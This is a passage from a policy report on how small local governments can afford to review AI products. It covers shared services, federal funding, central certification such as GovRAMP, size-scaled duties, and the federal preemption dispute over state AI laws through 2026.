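Economists have studied cooperation between municipalities for decades, mostly in services such as rubbish collection, with conflicting results. *Does Inter-Municipal Cooperation Really Reduce Delivery Costs?* (Germà Bel and Marianna Sebő, 2021) uses a meta-regression, which treats the findings of many earlier studies as data, to look for features that explain why they differ. Cooperation was more likely to cut costs where the municipalities had small populations. It was also more likely to do so when they delegated the service to a body above them instead of running it together.

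Both findings make sense for AI oversight. A small town has the most to gain from sharing a fixed cost, such as a specialist's salary, while a large city may already be big enough to employ one efficiently. Delegation helps because cooperation takes time. Suppose 50 towns need the same 40-hour product review, and each needs four more hours to fit the result to its own rules. If they worked separately, they would spend 2,000 hours on reviews. If they ran one review together and each sent an employee to six hours of meetings, they would spend 540 hours in all, 300 of them in meetings. If they left the review to a regional council, the total would be 240 hours.

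Savings from sharing also depend on the service. *It Depends on What You Share* (Aldag, Warner and Bel, 2020) covers 12 services in New York State's municipalities over two decades. Sharing was associated with lower costs for police, libraries, roads, sewers and solid waste, higher costs for planning and zoning, and no clear difference for fire protection or water. Reviewing an AI product may be more like planning than rubbish collection, since reviewing and planning both require judgement about local circumstances. A shared team should therefore handle the standard parts, such as accuracy tests and contract terms, and leave local judgements to each authority.

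These studies measure cost, so they leave out the main benefit for a town that has never vetted its software, which is getting any review at all. No meta-regression appears to have measured that benefit.

Councils reasonably worry about losing control, because a town with one vote among 50 can't set the shared team's priorities. Members may also pay too little and hope that others will make up the difference, as some Dutch municipalities have done with their environment agencies. Supporters answer that a town can limit what it hands over, for example by accepting a regional council's test results while its own board still decides whether to buy. That keeps the council in charge of the decision its residents would care about, but it doesn't stop members from underpaying.

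### Paying for it from above

National and state governments have good reason to pay for work that benefits more than the town doing it. Suppose 100 towns use a product with a fault that costs each of them $300 a year, and finding the fault takes $1,000 of staff time. A town searching alone would spend more than it saved in a year, but the group would save $30,000. A grant could pay for the search, or a central team could do it. Oates's theorem fails here because he assumed that the benefits stayed in one place.

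The weakness of this arrangement is that the government can stop paying. Membership of MS-ISAC, the shared cybersecurity centre, fell by about 70 percent after its federal funding ended. A town that relied on free help may also have let its own skills lapse, which could leave it worse off than if it had never had the help.

Federal money can also be used to influence states. In his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on states' AI laws. A state with a law that conflicted with his policy might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while receiving the money. He also directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding. A town could lose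 money it would have received through its state because of a law it had no part in writing. However, grant conditions generally need authority from Congress, so courts may not uphold all of these.

People who favour support from higher levels of government usually respond that no source of money is completely safe, and that governments can reduce the damage when they withdraw it. They could promise a year's notice, split the cost among federal, state and local budgets, or build a reserve. They could also pay for things that outlast the grant, such as a model contract or a bank of test questions with correct answers. A model contract would remain useful for years, but test results go out of date when vendors change their products, so testing needs a permanent budget more than most of the other work does.

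### Assessing a product once

A regulator or an independent assessor could check each product once, at the vendor's expense, before any local body buys it. Vendors have information that buyers lack, so they can prove a claim about their product far more cheaply than a town clerk can investigate it.

GovRAMP shows how this works for security. The nonprofit, known as StateRAMP until 2025, certifies cloud products for state and local governments, following the model of the federal government's FedRAMP programme. A vendor hires an accredited assessor, who tests the product against security controls from a federal catalogue. GovRAMP reviews the evidence and gives the product a status on a public list. To keep that status, the vendor must continue to supply evidence, such as regular scans for weaknesses. A school district can require GovRAMP status when it invites bids, or look the product up on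 the public list.

The GovAI Coalition mostly checks whether a vendor has completed its AI FactSheet, while GovRAMP has an outside assessor test the vendor's claims. But GovRAMP's certificate covers only security. A chatbot could protect every message it received and still give residents the wrong limit on fence height. Assessors can agree on how to check encryption, but there is no similar agreement on how to test a chatbot for accuracy or what error rate is acceptable.

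Certification is also expensive for small vendors. If an assessment costs $200,000, a vendor with 1,000 government customers can recover the cost by charging each $200, but a vendor with ten would have to charge each $20,000. Small towns may then have fewer products to choose from. GovRAMP eases the problem by offering lower statuses that vendors can earn on the way to full authorisation.

The main objection to assessing a product once, centrally, is that whether it works also depends on where and how people use it, as with hiring software in New York City. Defenders of central assessment mostly accept this and propose certifying only what stays the same everywhere. Under this approach, each town would still need to test a permit chatbot's answers about its own rules, which might take an afternoon.

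A single assessor's mistake would also affect every town that trusted the certificate. A state agency could reduce this risk if it collected complaints from all the towns after approving a product and had the power to withdraw the certificate.

### Scaling duties to size

Lawmakers can also require less of small bodies. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to consider how their rules affect small entities, including towns and school districts with fewer than 50,000 people. An agency that finds the burden too heavy can exempt these bodies, write simpler rules for them or give them more time. The Justice Department's 2024 rule on accessible government websites set the same standard for all state and local governments but gave those with fewer than 50,000 people an extra year to comply.

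Lighter rules for small local bodies can spare clerks paperwork that protects nobody. A town of 900 that uses AI only to edit its newsletter, for example, doesn't need a standing AI committee. But a resident whose benefits an AI system wrongly stops is harmed just as much in a small town as in a large city. If the 2,300 or so Pennsylvania municipalities with fewer than 10,000 residents average 2,500 each, exempting them from a rule would leave about 5.75 million of the state's roughly 13 million people without its protection.

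Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, small water systems that can't afford to meet a contaminant limit can sometimes get a variance, which lets them use a cheaper treatment that doesn't fully meet the limit but still protects health. An AI law could similarly let a small town skip a full impact assessment if a person made every decision about benefits.

Size is a more sensible basis for the duties of AI developers than for those of towns, because computing power and spending are rough signs of how dangerous a model could be, while a town's population has little to do with how much harm its software could do to one resident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all of these developers would have to publish a report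 on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent organisation to keep checking their safety measures.

Review requirements for local bodies would be better based on what the software decides than on the size of the body. Places of any size would need to do a proper review of tools that affect benefits, policing or a child's education, but almost none of newsletter tools. Supporters of size-based rules can fairly object that the smallest places still couldn't do the proper review. A state could address this by exempting a small town only if it joined a shared service that did the review for it.

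### How the preemption dispute began

Preemption occurs when a valid federal law overrides state or local law. *Printz* prevents Congress from ordering a city's staff to enforce a federal AI law, but it does not prevent Congress from preempting the city's own AI law.

The first major attempt to preempt AI laws was a committee text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in May 2025. For ten years, it would have barred any "State or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing a law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions such as laws that removed obstacles to AI. "Political subdivision" covers cities, counties and school districts, so the moratorium would probably have suspended New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. The House passed a version of the moratorium in a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

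Because a president can't repeal state laws, Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and she did so in a memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). The Commerce Department was to publish a list of onerous state laws by March 11, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.

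The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can't displace a law by itself. Commerce has to refer the law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to issue an order, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

### Colorado and the courts

Colorado was the only state whose AI law Trump singled out in the order. Its 2024 act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department then joined the case and argued that the act violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and religion (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Trump's adviser David Sacks said that companies should not have to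 alter truthful output to comply with diversity policies (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court never had to decide, because on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements.

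Colorado legislators and businesses had argued about the act from the start, so the lawsuit was not the only reason the state rewrote it. Still, the episode suggests that a federal lawsuit can influence a state without a ruling. It also matters to local buyers because the 2024 act required developers to tell businesses using their systems about training data and known limits, which is much of the information that goes in the AI FactSheet. A town buying the same product could have requested the same documents.

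Other states have been less cautious. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the order.

The FTC published its proposed policy statement in July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would consider it an unfair or deceptive practice for a company to skew its AI's output towards undisclosed goals. By that reasoning, a state law that forced a company to alter accurate output would conflict with federal law and be preempted. EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone and had no authority to preempt state laws. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia also sent a joint comment (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

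EPIC has the stronger legal position on the statement's status, because an agency's policy statement doesn't bind courts. A court could still agree with the FTC's reasoning in a particular case. Even then, it would barely affect Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias figures but doesn't require them to change their software's scores.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has moved towards narrower preemption. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years but left states free to regulate its use (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). LawAI, a legal research institute, judged it the best federal framework so far for the most advanced AI, but said that Congress should not pass it as written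 and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four co-sponsors, two from each party, and the House referred it to committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It would stop states and local governments from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Catastrophic risk here means harm from one incident on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would leave in place general laws, rules for organisations and people that use AI, protections for children, and states' rules on their own purchases.

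Trahan has since proposed going further in the states' favour. The "floor preemption" in her November summary of the bill would override only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which law was stronger if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but audited fewer companies.

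| Proposal | State or local rules at risk | What would replace them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most AI-specific rules, for ten years | No new federal standard | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive order | "Onerous" state AI laws, through lawsuits and funding conditions | Nothing until Congress acts | In force, but no court has ruled on its theory |
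| FTC statement | Laws that make companies alter accurate output | The federal ban on deceptive practices | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk | Federal duties on the same subjects | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Federal duties as a minimum | Under revision |

Congress had enacted no general preemption of AI laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control the House from January, so the floor version is more likely to advance there, but a bill would still have to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

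### What each side would put in place of local rules

Trump argues for preemption on the grounds that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for new companies, and slow the United States in its race with rivals. He also argues that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The compliance burden could be real for a small vendor that sells to school districts in 30 states, though it already deals with 30 sets of student privacy laws. The Student Data Privacy Consortium's standard agreement shows that shared paperwork can make different state laws manageable without abolishing them.

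Obernolte and Trahan make a better case for a single standard because they would replace the rules it displaces. A briefing from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) on the June draft describes joint enforcement by federal and state attorneys general, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act keeps that design, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. This helps small towns, which could never audit a company like OpenAI themselves. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, similarly overrides newer local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

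Opponents of preemption fear that federal law will remove more than it replaces. Under the 2025 moratorium, a city would have lost its AI-specific rules on hiring or policing without getting federal ones in return. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, also argues that the president has no authority to abolish state laws. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem because it regulates developers and leaves rules for users in place. Local Law 144 would probably survive, since it applies to employers. But the federal audits wouldn't check for a biased score or a wrong answer about a fence.

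Most small local bodies have no AI rules for private companies, so they have little to lose directly from preemption. They depend more on their power as buyers, and the proposals could be clearer about protecting it. Trump's order directs the officials drafting legislation to exempt "State government procurement and use of AI" from preemption, and the FRONTIER Act preserves "State procurement and use rules". Neither phrase mentions towns or school districts. The order's exception also applies only to the legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits.

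A town would still have a good legal argument. In a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court held that federal labour law did not preempt a state agency's terms for its own construction project, because the agency was acting as a buyer. But in 1986 the Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that repeatedly broke labour law, because the state's aim was to punish them. A school district that demands test results for the reading app it is buying looks much more like the Boston agency. Congress could remove the need for this argument by adding the words "and local" to the exception.
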